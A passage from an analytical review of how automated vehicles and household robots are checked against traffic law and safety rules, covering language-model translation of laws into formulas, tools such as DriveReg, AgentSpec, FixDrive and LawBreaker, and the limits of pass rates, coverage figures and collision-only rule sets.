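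Prolog also has no built-in operators for time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a fixed ban. The translations often captured exceptions introduced by "unless", but they did not consistently specify which rule takes priority when two conflict. Zin and colleagues suggest adding defeasible logic, as in the fourth section's example of a police officer at a red light.

### Judging actions without a formula

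A language model can also judge each action as the situation arises, without using a formula. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes this approach from translating the rules into formulas once. When the law changes, the developer replaces a document instead of rewriting formulas.

DriveReg, which Cai and colleagues built, uses a vision-language model to describe the view from the car's cameras and write a search query. The system searches local laws, driving manuals and court cases for relevant paragraphs, then picks out the relevant sentences. GPT-4o then labels each possible action, such as turning left while slowing down, as compliant or not and as safe or not. An action is compliant if it breaks no binding rule, and safe if it also follows advice such as taking care near a crosswalk.

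The test set has 500 scenarios, 360 of them written descriptions and 140 taken from real drives. In the hardest written scenarios, GPT-4o on its own judged compliance correctly for 86 per cent of actions. Giving it the retrieved rules raised this to 95 per cent, and the full system reached 99 per cent. The retrieved rules helped most with local law, such as Boston's requirement to stay in the right lane unless passing or preparing to turn left.

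DriveReg was less accurate on real scenes. It judged compliance correctly for 94 per cent of actions in Boston, 95 per cent in Los Angeles and 91 per cent in Singapore, still ahead of GPT-4o's 86, 91 and 84 per cent. Some failures came from perception. When the system mistook a solid lane marking for a broken one, it could retrieve the right rule and still approve an illegal lane change.

Cai and colleagues also ran DriveReg in a car in Los Angeles while a human drove. A decision took about two seconds with written reasoning and about one second without it. This may be fast enough to decide whether to turn at the next junction, but it is too slow to react to a pedestrian who steps out. The actions are also too coarse for many rules. For example, you can't tell from "Go forward with acceleration" whether the car will exceed the speed limit.

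DriveReg is also harder to inspect because it has no formula. A regulator can read a formula before the car reaches the road and know that it will not change. DriveReg interprets the law again for each scene, so the regulator can only check a sample of its answers. It cites the rules it used, though, which helps explain mistakes afterwards.

### Rules written by o1

AgentSpec's rules are short if-then programs, which may be easier for a model to write than temporal logic. In 2025, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 a description of the agent and its tools, along with three sample rules, and had it write new ones. They tested these on the same kinds of agent as their hand-written rules.

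For driving, o1 wrote six rules to prevent violations in eight scenarios. Its rules passed five scenarios, while the hand-written rules passed all eight. Two of the failures involved traffic lights, where the rule didn't specify the correct response. The third involved a Chinese provision that limits speed to 30 km/h in fog or rain. The model's rule applied the limit only in the fast lane, so a car in any other lane could drive through fog at full speed. This error is easy to miss when reading the rule quickly because the speed limit itself is correct.

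A pass doesn't show that a rule is good, either. The rules that passed include the collision rule from the fifth section, which causes needless sudden stops.

For household robots, people first summarised the benchmark's hazards as ten guidelines, and o1 turned these into rules. One guideline was not to pour liquids "to prevent unsafe results". The resulting rule banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The guideline didn't specify which results were unsafe, and a ban was the simplest rule that prevented them all. Other rules were too narrow. One about lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was picking one up, and another didn't cover putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

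The main result for these rules is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues say the rules stopped 95.56 per cent of risky cases, but they also call this figure precision and report recall as 70.96 per cent. The share of risky cases stopped is recall, so the two descriptions of the 95.56 per cent figure can't both be right.

The paper may have swapped the names "precision" and "recall". The test used 225 risky cases, and stopping 215 of them gives 95.56 per cent. If the rules also blocked 88 safe tasks, 215 of their 303 interventions would have been justified, which is 70.96 per cent. The team also used the benchmark's safe tasks to calculate the lower figure, and of the two measures, only precision requires them. On this reading, the rules miss about 4 per cent of hazards, but about 29 per cent of their interventions are unjustified, which would fit a ban on pouring. If the names are correct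 as printed, the rules miss 29 per cent of hazards, which is too many to rely on them in a kitchen.

### Does matching a reference text make a rule correct?

After matching provisions to situations, Jian and colleagues had their model write what the car must and must not do in 896 combinations of features. They compared its text with requirements that people had written, using a measure of shared words. Their method scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, about twice as high as the best alternatives.

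Counting shared words is a poor measure of legal correctness. Suppose the reference answer is "reduce speed to 30 km/h". The answer "reduce speed to 50 km/h" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8, although it would let the car exceed the limit by 20 km/h. The correct paraphrase "slow to 30 km/h" scores only 0.67. Jian and colleagues also count shared pairs of neighbouring words, which favours the correct answer here, but only by 0.57 to 0.5. Their third measure compares meanings and is fairer to paraphrases, but it may still treat 30 and 50 as similar. The scores show that the method finds the right topics far more often than its rivals, but they don't measure how often a car that followed the text would be driving legally.

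Jian and colleagues also sort every requirement into duties and prohibitions. This leaves no category for permissions, such as those in China's traffic-light provision.

Manas and colleagues use a better test, because they accept any formula with the same meaning as the reference. But the reference can be wrong, and a model that reproduces the error is still marked correct. Their reference formula for roundabouts and crossroads requires a car to give way to pedestrians and cyclists unless sign 205 is present. In Germany, sign 205 is the give-way sign, so the formula removes the duty to yield where a sign tells drivers to yield.

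### What a human reviewer has to check

Manas and colleagues argue that editing a model's draft is easier than writing a formula from scratch. A draft probably does make the writing easier, but if 13 of 48 formulas are wrong and nobody knows which, a reviewer has to check all 48 against the law. Zin and colleagues also leave it to human experts to judge whether a translation is legally sound.

Running each rule on short invented traces for which a lawyer has already decided the answer is a better check than relying on the formula or the model's explanation. Specialists overlooked the single blink in their own example, and the model's explanation may describe what the rule should do while the code does something else.

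| Mistake | Trace that exposes it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The fog limit covers only the fast lane | A car does 50 km/h in the slow lane in fog | Violation |
| "And" stands in for "or" | A car at a roundabout fails to yield to a pedestrian | Violation |
| One blink counts as signalling | A car signals for a tenth of a second, then pulls out | Violation |
| The rule bans all pouring | A robot waters a houseplant | No violation |

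The last row matters because a rule that forbids everything passes every test that contains only violations. Each exception in the law also needs a trace, as does each pair of rules that can conflict. A person should write these traces from the law itself, because a model that got the provision wrong may repeat the mistake in the test.

Traces can't show whether a threshold is right. If a model supplies a number that the provision doesn't contain, the reviewer has to find out whether it comes from a court, comes from a standard or has no source. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and newer ones probably confuse "and" with "or" less often. But if the law doesn't contain a number, even a better model can't find it there, so someone with the authority to choose one still has to.

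## What does it mean for an agent to be fully compliant in a scenario?

Once somebody has set the rules and their numbers, a developer can run the agent and report how often it obeyed them. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec, their language for trigger rules, "enforces 100% compliance by autonomous vehicles". The meaning of this figure depends on which rules the team checked, how often it ran each scenario and how much it varied the conditions.

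### Four layers of compliance

A claim of compliance can have four layers, each harder to establish than the one above it in the table.

| Layer | Claim | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single rule | One trace meets one rule | The car breaks another rule in the same run |
| Full set | One trace meets every rule in the set | The next run of the same scenario turns out differently |
| Every run | Every run of the scenario meets every rule | A pedestrian who walks slightly faster changes the result |
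| Every variation | Every run of every variation meets every rule | The set lacks a rule, or the car meets a situation outside the scenario |

A claim that an agent complies with a full set of rules is limited by what those rules can check. *μDrive* (2024), which presents a language for adjusting how Apollo drives, describes a simulated crash in which Apollo turned on a green light without yielding to a vehicle going straight on. The trace had positive robustness for all three parts of the formula for China's traffic-light provision, because the checking software couldn't determine who had right of way. The researchers found the violation only by inspecting the run themselves. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same situation against a rule that the car must stay more than 10 centimetres from every other vehicle, and Apollo failed every run.

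Testing can't fully establish that an agent complies in every variation of a scenario. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tabulates verdicts for lane changes that begin from a grid of values, and a small change in one value can change the verdict. A scenario with five adjustable quantities and ten values for each has 100,000 combinations. The scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At that rate, one computer would need about two and a half years to run every combination once, and the values between the grid points would still be untested.

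A proof can cover every variation that its assumptions allow. For example, the verified planning described in the fifth section rules out collisions caused by the car in all of those variations.

### What AgentSpec's 100 per cent covers

Wang and colleagues took eight simulated scenarios from FixDrive in which Apollo usually breaks a requirement. They also adopted six rules from FixDrive and used AgentSpec to enforce them. The table shows how often Apollo met each requirement without help and what share of FixDrive's attempted repairs worked.

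| Scenario | Requirement | Apollo alone | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on green without yielding and crashes | No collision | 0% | 30% |
| Turns left at a stop sign without yielding and crashes | No collision | 0% | 50% |
| Enters a junction on yellow | Article 38 | 20% | 45% |
| Enters a junction on red | Article 38 | 0% | 100% |
| Stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | Article 44 | 20% | 20% |
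| Exceeds 30 km/h in fog or rain | Article 46 | 0% | 100% |
| Drives into a congested junction | Article 53 | 0% | 50% |
| Gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | Finish the journey | 0% | 15% |

With AgentSpec, the "pass" rate was 100 per cent in all eight scenarios. Wang and colleagues define this rate as the proportion of runs that complied with traffic rules, but they don't give the number of runs.

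FixDrive tested each scenario against only the requirement named beside it, and AgentSpec's results follow the same layout. AgentSpec's 100 per cent therefore appears to mean that every recorded run of each scenario met that scenario's one requirement. It doesn't show that the car in the red-light scenario also kept its distance or reached its destination, and AgentSpec reports no variations of the eight scenarios.

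Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues say more accurately that AgentSpec prevented violations in all the tested scenarios. But they kept the broader wording in the abstract of the version published at a software engineering conference in April 2026.

The narrower result is still a real improvement. Apollo alone failed at least 80% of its runs in every scenario, so a perfect score in all eight is unlikely to be luck unless there were very few runs.

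### Rules tested on the violations they repair

FixDrive starts by looking for two moments in a recording of a violation. The violation moment is the first step at which the robustness of the trace so far falls to zero or below. The near-miss moment is the first step at which it falls to a chosen threshold. For example, suppose the speed limit is 60 km/h and a car gains 1 km/h at each step from a standstill. With a threshold of 5, the near miss comes at step 55 and the violation at step 60.

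Software then draws both moments as pictures of the road and sends them to GPT-4 Turbo, along with the weather, the text of the law and Apollo's current settings. The model writes a repair in the μDrive language, such as "within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead, follow at 10 metres". Each repair takes less than 15 minutes of computing and costs about 8 US cents. In the red-light scenario, all 20 repairs worked when the model received pictures, but only three did when it received a written description.

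The FixDrive team generated 20 repairs for each scenario and tested each one in that scenario. They counted a repair as successful only if the car then committed no violation. They calculated the pass rate from successful repairs alone, so FixDrive's own pass rate is 100 per cent by definition. The share of repairs that worked is more informative, and it averages about 51 per cent.

Choosing the best of many attempts can make a flawed repair look perfect. A repair that fails in 10 per cent of runs has a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure. If a developer tests 20 different repairs of this quality, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 93 per cent. Developers can correct for this by running the chosen repair again and counting only the new runs. AgentSpec's runs may have served this purpose, but it is impossible to judge how well without knowing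 how many there were.

Sun and colleagues also chose the near-miss threshold using these eight scenarios. They tried seven values, and 15 was the only one that led to a working repair in all eight within ten attempts. The best threshold for other violations may well differ.

Wang and colleagues describe their rules as manually implemented, but their collision rule has the same condition and the same five settings as one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for FixDrive. At least one of their rules therefore seems to be a model's suggestion that had already passed a test on the same crash.

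Testing a rule on the violation it was written to repair shows that the repair works for that violation. To find out whether it works for others, a team would have to write rules from some violations and test them on different ones. Sun and colleagues partly did this by running Apollo with all 22 of their repairs in 269 official Apollo scenarios. They checked whether the car finished and whether it had an accident, but not whether it obeyed traffic laws.

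### How much do runs without a failure prove?

If an agent fails in a share p of runs, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely. For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
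|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sun and colleagues repeated each FixDrive experiment 20 times. If Wang and colleagues did the same, their perfect score in any one scenario would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Pooling all eight scenarios gives 160 runs and a bound of 1.9 per cent on the average failure rate, but one scenario could still have a rate near 14 per cent if the others had almost no failures. A bound of 0.1 per cent for a single scenario would require 3,000 runs, or about 27 days of computing at 13 minutes each.

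The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of failing. If the simulator and the driving software are both fully deterministic, every run of the same scenario gives the same result, so one run is enough to show what happens in that exact scenario. Repeating it provides no information about other scenarios.

Many simulators aren't deterministic, even when developers expect them to be. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA may give inconsistent results, for reasons that include bugs and the rendering engine. The agent can also make results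 vary. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a deterministic simulation of lifts in which the dispatching software makes random choices, so the same test can end differently.

Sun and colleagues repeated their runs because the simulator has some randomness, for example from programs running at the same time. This randomness makes repeated runs worthwhile, but it may be the wrong kind of variation to test. Small timing differences between programs have little to do with how fast a pedestrian walks or how late another driver brakes. Twenty such runs can bound how often computer timing causes a failure, but they don't measure the failure rate across real variations of the scenario.

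To estimate that rate, a tester would have to choose the pedestrian's speed and the other conditions at random for each run. The same formula then gives a bound for the whole range of variations, provided the draws reflect how often each condition occurs on the road.

### Passes from rules that never applied

A run counts towards the bound only if it tested the rule. For example, a run in which the light stays green does not count for a yellow-light rule, because it satisfies the rule only vacuously.

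*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple check. For a rule of the form

G(trigger ⇒ F[0,K] response)

the tester also evaluates a second formula on the same trace:

G ¬trigger

If the trace satisfies the second formula, the trigger never occurred and the pass is vacuous. If 12 of 20 successful runs are vacuous, only eight tested the rule, and the upper bound on the failure rate when the trigger occurs rises from 14 to 31 per cent.

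The crash at the green light shows why a positive margin cannot replace this check. The light was green, so the yellow and red parts of the formula evidently never applied, yet their robustness was 1.0 and 2.0. The software probably stores colours as numbers, in which case the margins measure only how far the code for green is from those for yellow and red.

FixDrive's repaired runs in the yellow-light and red-light scenarios look more meaningful. Their margins for these two parts were about 0.5, the score of a stationary car under the requirement "speed below 0.5", so the car probably did stop at a light.

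A related check, which needs no trace, finds parts of a formula that can never affect the result. One example in the 2016 paper requires that within ten seconds the speed exceed 100, or that it exceed 80 within ten seconds after that. Any car that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80, so the first condition is redundant, and whoever wrote the formula probably meant something else. Software can detect this by replacing each part with "false" and testing whether the formula's meaning changes.

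### Why should a parked car fail?

A rule set has to require progress. If it contains only prohibitions, a car that never leaves its parking space is fully compliant, because it never speeds, runs a red light or follows another vehicle too closely.

In FixDrive, the "finish journey" rule is

G(F[0,200] speed > 0.5 ∨ destination within 5)

At every moment, the car must either be within 5 metres of its destination or exceed 0.5 km/h at some point in the next 200 units of time. The unit is presumably seconds, because FixDrive's traces have about 100 steps per second, and a limit of 200 steps would fail any car that waited more than two seconds at a red light. In the scenario with the stationary vehicle, Apollo's average robustness was −0.42, which suggests that it was stuck, with a top speed of about 0.08 km/h in the worst 200-unit period.

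Despite its name, the formula doesn't require the car to finish. A car that circles the block for ever satisfies it, and so does one that creeps forward once every three minutes. Adding

F[0,T] destination within 5

would close this gap, though somebody would have to choose a time limit T that allows for ordinary traffic.

A progress rule also has to apply in the same runs as the other rules. If a tester checks the red-light scenario only against the traffic-light formula, a car that parks 50 metres before the junction passes. FixDrive's repairs don't seem to achieve compliance by stopping the car early, since with all of them active Apollo finished 253 of the 269 official scenarios, including all 244 it had finished without them. It still left 16 unfinished, so it would not be fully compliant with a rule that required it to reach its destination.

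*BehAVExplor* (2023), a testing system that requires the vehicle to reach its destination, found two common reasons why Apollo fails to do so. Apollo may stay behind a slow vehicle and not change lanes early enough, or it may move into the same space as another vehicle at the same time, leaving both stuck.

An agent can make progress and avoid collisions without being fully compliant. Sun and colleagues developed LawBreaker partly because earlier tests checked little beyond these, so a car that jumped every red light without hitting anyone could pass them.

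### Pass rates, margins and violation scores

A pass rate doesn't show whether a car stopped comfortably or by luck. Robustness does, but higher robustness isn't always better. In the red-light scenario, REDriver, the plan-repairing system from the fifth section, passed 85 per cent of runs with an average green-light margin of 11.52. FixDrive's repairs passed every run with a green-light margin of only 2.84.

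The green-light part requires a speed above 0.5 km/h, so its margin is roughly the car's speed minus 0.5. REDriver's higher score means its car was moving at about 12 km/h near the green light, while FixDrive's was moving at about 3 km/h. *μDrive* attributes a similar fall in its own results to slowing down before junctions, which it specified because a Californian driving manual advises it. FixDrive's lower margin therefore reflects more cautious driving.

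Robustness is more useful for the no-collision rule. In the first crash scenario, the repaired car had an average robustness of 1.37, so it typically came no closer than about 1.5 metres to another vehicle. But once two vehicles touch, the distance is zero and the robustness is −0.1, whether they scrape bumpers or collide head-on. Apollo scored −0.1 in both crash scenarios, so its scores don't measure how serious either crash was.

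A rulebook's violation score can separate two collisions by impact energy, but it is zero for every compliant run, so it can't reveal a near miss. A tester who wants to know how often an agent fails, how badly it fails and how close it comes to failing needs the failure rate, the violation score and the margin. The lowest margin across the runs is safer to report than the average, because 19 comfortable runs can hide one near miss in an average.

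### Obeying the rules, avoiding blame and driving carefully

An agent can meet every rule in the set and still be to blame for a crash, or be blameless and still drive in a way no careful person would. The table compares the three standards in four cases. The first case uses only the traffic-light formula, and the other three use only the no-collision rule.

| What the car does | Met the rule? | Free of blame? | Drove as a careful human would? |
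|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on green into a vehicle going straight on | Yes | No | No |
| Stops at its destination and is hit from behind | No | Yes | Probably |
| Stops suddenly for a parked car beside its lane, and the driver behind stops in time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the same, but the driver behind is too close and hits it | No | Yes, under RSS | No |

The second case comes from FixDrive's test in the official scenarios, where Apollo had nine accidents without the repairs and eight with them. Sun and colleagues say the car caused none of those eight, because "irrational" vehicles or pedestrians ran into it from behind, usually after it had stopped at its destination. The no-collision formula has no exception for this, so a car fails even when it could hardly have prevented the crash.

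The car behaves the same way in the last two cases, so whether it meets the rule depends only on the driver behind. Under RSS, that driver is at fault unless the car in front brakes harder than the assumed limit. The model-written collision rule from the fifth section makes a car stop like this, yet it passed both no-collision scenarios. Wang and colleagues prefer their other collision rule because it lets the car slow down, follow or overtake smoothly.

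Testers can consider who was at fault when they assess a violation. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024) generates scenarios from videos of traffic without accidents, then checks whether another road user's illegal action caused each of Apollo's safety violations. This keeps developers from spending time on crashes that no software could have avoided. But it can also lead them to excuse avoidable crashes, since a careful driver often avoids a collision that would have been someone else's fault.

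The careful-human standard is the hardest to compute, because it requires comparing the agent with a person or a model of a person. Average drivers are a poor reference, because most drivers in the German motorway study broke at least one rule. A tester could instead show recordings to driving examiners and ask whether they would have intervened. Examiners would sometimes disagree, and they could review only a small share of the runs that a formula can check overnight. But they would notice a needless stop beside a parked car, which would pass under the no-collision rule.

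## Which situations do rule sets miss, and how are they found?

If a rule set has no rule against stopping needlessly beside a parked car, a vehicle can do so and still pass. Rule sets have other kinds of gaps too, and how a tester can find a gap depends on what caused it.

| Cause of the gap | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody encoded the provision | A car speeds, but the rules don't cover speed | Pass |
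| The checker can't observe a predicate | Apollo provides no data on its fog lights | Depends on how the checker treats missing data |
| Perception failed, so the rule never applied | The car misses a stop sign | Pass |
| The rule lacks an exception | A car leaves its lane to avoid a fallen rider | Violation |
| Lawful driving causes harm | A car at the speed limit hits a child who runs out | Pass, unless a rule covers collisions |
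| Permitted steps add up to a hazard | A robot mops a hall, turns off the light and calls someone to dinner | Pass |

Some rule sets used in testing are very short. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) checks for only four violations: hitting another vehicle, crossing a solid line, running a red light, and standing still for more than 15 seconds when the car could continue. A car could pass the test while driving at twice the speed limit. As the list is worded, hitting a pedestrian isn't a violation either, although the scenarios include pedestrians.

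If a predicate can't be observed, the verdict depends on a default value. Apollo provides no data on fog lights or hazard lights to LawBreaker, the testing system from the second section. If software treats a missing fog-light reading as "off", every drive in thick fog breaks the rule, and if it treats the reading as "on", every drive passes. Sun and colleagues report that Apollo broke Article 58, on warning signals, but this result may reflect the missing data more than the driving.

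In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a simulated test of obedience to road signs, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues trained a planner to obey signs, then removed the signs' meanings from its input but left the posts in place as unlabelled objects. The planner then obeyed the sign in 29 per cent of runs, down from 90 per cent. The checker caught these violations because it takes the signs from the simulator. A monitor that relied on the car's own perception would have passed the same runs because it would have had no sign meanings to check against.

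A missing exception is easier to notice than the other gaps because it causes false alarms. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. A strict lane-keeping rule counts the swerve as a violation, and anyone who watches the recording will question the rule. The other gaps mostly result in passes, which testers have less reason to investigate.

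Lawful driving can also cause harm. Suppose a car passes a row of parked cars at the 50 km/h limit and a child runs out 15 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the child at about 29 km/h. At 30 km/h, it would have stopped within 9 metres. A court might decide that the car should have been going slower, but a check against a rule set that contains only the posted limit would find no violation.

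In the mopping example, rules that check one action at a time allow all three actions, even though the person may slip on a wet floor in the dark. A rule against this hazard has to specify the combination, as the stove rule in the sixth section does.

### How LawBreaker searches for violations

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by running it on many altered inputs until some make it fail. LawBreaker's inputs are traffic scenarios, and a failure is a broken traffic law. It starts by splitting each formula into the different ways a car could break it. For example, the formula

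G((a ∨ b) ⇒ c)

fails if a occurs without c, or if b occurs without c:

F(a ∧ ¬c)

F(b ∧ ¬c)

If a is a red light, b is a stop sign and c is standing still, the car can run the light or the sign. Without this split, a search could find a hundred cars running red lights and never try a stop sign. The search then works as follows:

1. LawBreaker generates 20 random scenarios and runs them in a simulator with Apollo driving.
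2. It measures how close each run came to each violation it hasn't found yet. For an 80 km/h limit, the violation formula is F(speed > 80), so a run with a top speed of 74 km/h scores −6. A score of zero or more counts as a violation.
3. It saves each scenario that produced a new violation and removes that violation from the list. For every other violation, it keeps the scenario that came closest.
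4. It creates 20 new scenarios by combining and mutating the ones it kept, favouring those that came closest. A mutation might move a pedestrian, speed up another vehicle or change the weather.
5. It repeats the process for 20 generations, which makes 420 scenarios in one run.

The scores guide the search, because a run that reached 74 km/h is a better starting point than one that reached 62, even though neither broke the limit. Yes-or-no predicates, such as whether the car is overtaking, give less guidance because they don't measure how close the car came to breaking the rule.

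### The results from 2022

Sun and colleagues tested Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 against 24 Chinese traffic laws. Apollo broke 14 of them, and 173 test cases also contained an accident. Some violations were dangerous, such as driving fast in heavy rain or misjudging the distance to a turning bus while overtaking it. Others were just inefficient, such as when Apollo needed to change lanes after a junction to reach its destination but kept driving in a loop and never arrived.

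Apollo 6.0 broke more laws than the older version and had more accidents, 96 compared with 77. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a deep-learning model that made the newer version drive more aggressively. So a developer can't assume that a new version still obeys the laws the old one obeyed.

LawBreaker's guided search found only slightly more violations than random testing. The 24 laws gave 82 possible violations, and LawBreaker found an average of 23 per run across three road layouts and both versions of Apollo, compared with 20 for random testing. A single layout can't produce all 82, so the violations LawBreaker missed aren't evidence of good driving.

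The accident figure also omits any crash in which Apollo kept every encoded law, because Sun and colleagues counted an accident only if Apollo broke a law in the same run. The omitted crashes are the ones most likely to reveal a missing rule. The tests couldn't reveal perception failures either, because Apollo received the simulator's own record of its surroundings. The developer recommended this setup because the perception software was unfinished.

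### What later tests found

Methods of searching for traffic violations have improved since 2022. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* presents SLaFE, a tool that made Apollo break all ten of the Chinese and American rules tested. VioHawk, an earlier tool, made it break nine, and LawBreaker made it break two.

SLaFE calculates a score, which is the forbidden share of the space the car could soon reach. If the car can reach 200 square metres and 50 of them are on an occupied pedestrian crossing, the score is 0.25. SLaFE then adds vehicles to the lawful part of that space, which pushes the car towards the crossing. It also reuses promising scenarios for similar rules, which cut the average number of simulations per rule from 11.7 to 5.5. SLaFE averaged 5.1 minutes per rule, compared with 9.0 for VioHawk, but the comparison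 favours SLaFE because its clock for each rule starts only when the previous violation occurs.

In *ROMAN* (2026), Chi, Wu and colleagues report that Apollo broke all 81 clauses of Chinese law they tested. At junctions of two-way roads, LawBreaker produced violations of all but eight clauses. It did far worse in the SLaFE comparison, where seven of the ten rules were American and six of those seven concerned parking or pedestrians at crossings. These rankings therefore depend heavily on the choice of rules and starting scenarios.

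These results are less informative about whether the cars have improved. SLaFE tested Apollo 7.0, just one major version newer than the software LawBreaker tested in 2022. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also found traffic-light, stop-sign and speeding violations in Apollo. A broader study, *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), found at least seven crashes or rule violations across a group of systems including Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving platform.

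Smirnova and colleagues tested newer planners, some published in 2025. Eight standard planners obeyed the sign and reached their destination in 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of runs. These planners had no explicit access to the rules, so the low scores mostly reflect what their developers left out. After training on examples of lawful driving, one planner improved from 5.9 to 72.3 per cent. In most of its remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination.

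All these tests used open-source platforms or research planners, so they don't show how often a commercial robotaxi would fail. Companies may also struggle to adopt the methods. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) considered one violation fuzzer promising, but many of their scenarios are recordings they can't freely change.

### Finding a rule that nobody wrote

Fuzzing finds violations of the rules in a rule set, but it can't reveal a rule that is missing from the set. For example, LawBreaker's formula for China's traffic-light provision leaves out the duty not to hinder pedestrians while turning. If the search produces a scenario in which a car cuts across a pedestrian's path, the scenario doesn't violate that formula, so the search has no basis for keeping it, however long it runs.

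Hazard analysis starts from possible harm instead of a list of rules. Labzhaniia and colleagues name ISO 21448 among the standards for validating automated vehicles. The standard covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though no component has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see into low sun.

Under this approach, engineers describe what a function should do, ask how its behaviour could hurt someone, and look for conditions that could trigger that behaviour. For automatic braking, they might ask what happens if the car brakes when there is no obstacle. Steam from a manhole could look like a solid obstacle, and the driver behind might be too close to stop. The engineers could then write a rule that no traffic code contains, about when the car may brake hard for an object that only one sensor detects.

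The standard requires developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The unknown ones are harder because an analysis covers only what its participants think of. Developers therefore also need to run varied road tests and simulations and investigate anything unexpected.

Crash records can reveal hazards that nobody thought of. Chang and colleagues used a language model to help turn collision reports into test scenarios. To look for a missing rule, a tester could replay a crash and check whether any road user broke a rule before impact. If nobody did, the rule set probably lacks one. But most crash records involve human drivers, and a self-driving car may fail in ways that people don't. Near misses are more common than crashes and, if recorded, can reveal a hazard before it injures anyone.

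Comparing a self-driving car with human drivers can reveal rules that people follow but haven't written down. Suppose most drivers slow to 35 km/h beside a busy playground where the limit is 50 km/h, and the self-driving car doesn't. The car has broken no encoded rule, but the difference is worth investigating. Someone still has to judge whether the car should copy the human behavior, because people also share bad habits, such as speeding.

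Human assessors help find situations that a rule set misses only if they can report dangers that break no rule. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) compares automated counts of rule violations with counts by human assessors, and the two agree in most cases. This is useful evidence that the checker works, although the totals can match even when the two disagree about which violations occurred. It is weak evidence that the rule set is complete, because people counting rule violations have little reason to mention other dangers.

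### What does a coverage figure count?

Testers use coverage to measure how much of a list they have tested. The figure depends on what the list contains.

| What is on the list | Example | What full coverage would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | 24 laws that LawBreaker could test | All 12 Chinese motorway rules, which the simulator couldn't test |
| Branches of formulas | 82 ways to break those laws | Duties that the formulas leave out |
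| Combinations of scenario features | 896 in the data used by Jian and colleagues | Combinations that never occurred in the data |
| Road signs | 34 in the test by Smirnova and colleagues | Warning signs and restrictions that apply only at certain times |

Jian and colleagues arrived at the 896 combinations by cutting 5,897 scenarios into 104,608 short segments and merging segments with identical features. Their taxonomy has 227 features, which gives more than 25,000 possible pairs alone. Many pairs can't occur, such as "single lane" and "two lanes", but others may be missing from the recordings. The count also leaves out any differences in the speed and timing of other road users between segments with the same features.

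Testing each rule separately also misses interactions between rules. Smirnova and colleagues build each scenario around one target rule. *DriveCombo* (2026) combines two to five rules that could apply at once, such as slowing down in fog and slowing down on ice. The 310 provisions that Jian and colleagues collected form nearly 48,000 pairs, so a tester has to work out which pairs can apply at once and matter.

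Test coverage can fall when a rule set improves. A team that has tested all 80 of its rules has 100 per cent coverage. If it then adds ten missing rules, coverage drops to 89 per cent until it tests them. Rewarding high coverage therefore gives the team a reason not to look for missing rules. Counting the new rules that each crash review or hazard analysis produces would also be useful. If that number stays high, the rule set is probably far from complete.

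### Does a collision rule catch the rest?

One reply is that a short list is good enough if it includes a general rule against collisions. The rule doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing how a crash will happen, and a simulator can check it exactly. In the previous section, it caught Apollo's crash on a green light, even though the drive satisfied the traffic-light formula.

Smirnova and colleagues provide a way to test this reply. They ranked nine planners by collision rate and by how often each planner obeyed the sign and arrived. The correlation between the rankings was −0.93, where −1 would mean that planners with fewer collisions always did better on signs. For rules about routes, such as no-entry signs and one-way streets, the correlation was 0.07. Six of the nine planners never succeeded on those rules, so the 0.07 is weak evidence by itself.

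CaRL, a planner that learned to drive by trial and error, reached its destination in 73.7 per cent of runs, but it both arrived and obeyed the sign in only about 2.9 per cent. It therefore arrived after breaking the rule in roughly 71 per cent of runs. It had a collision in 21 per cent of runs. Even if all those collisions happened in runs where it broke the rule and still arrived, a rule that checks only for collisions would have missed the violation in about half of all runs.

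The collision rule is not enough on its own, even though many of these violations may hurt nobody. Driving the wrong way up an empty street, for example, is dangerous only if someone comes the other way. A tester can repeat the scenario with oncoming traffic, which is a good reason to vary the traffic in every test. But the tester must first know that the street is one-way, and that requires the rule missing from the short list.

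On a real road, the collision rule also depends on perception, and a version triggered only by contact comes too late to prevent the harm. Requiring a safe distance gives an earlier warning, but neither version covers harm without contact, such as when a person slips in a hall that a robot mopped before moving to another room.

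## How have driverless cars broken traffic law on public roads, and who answers for it?

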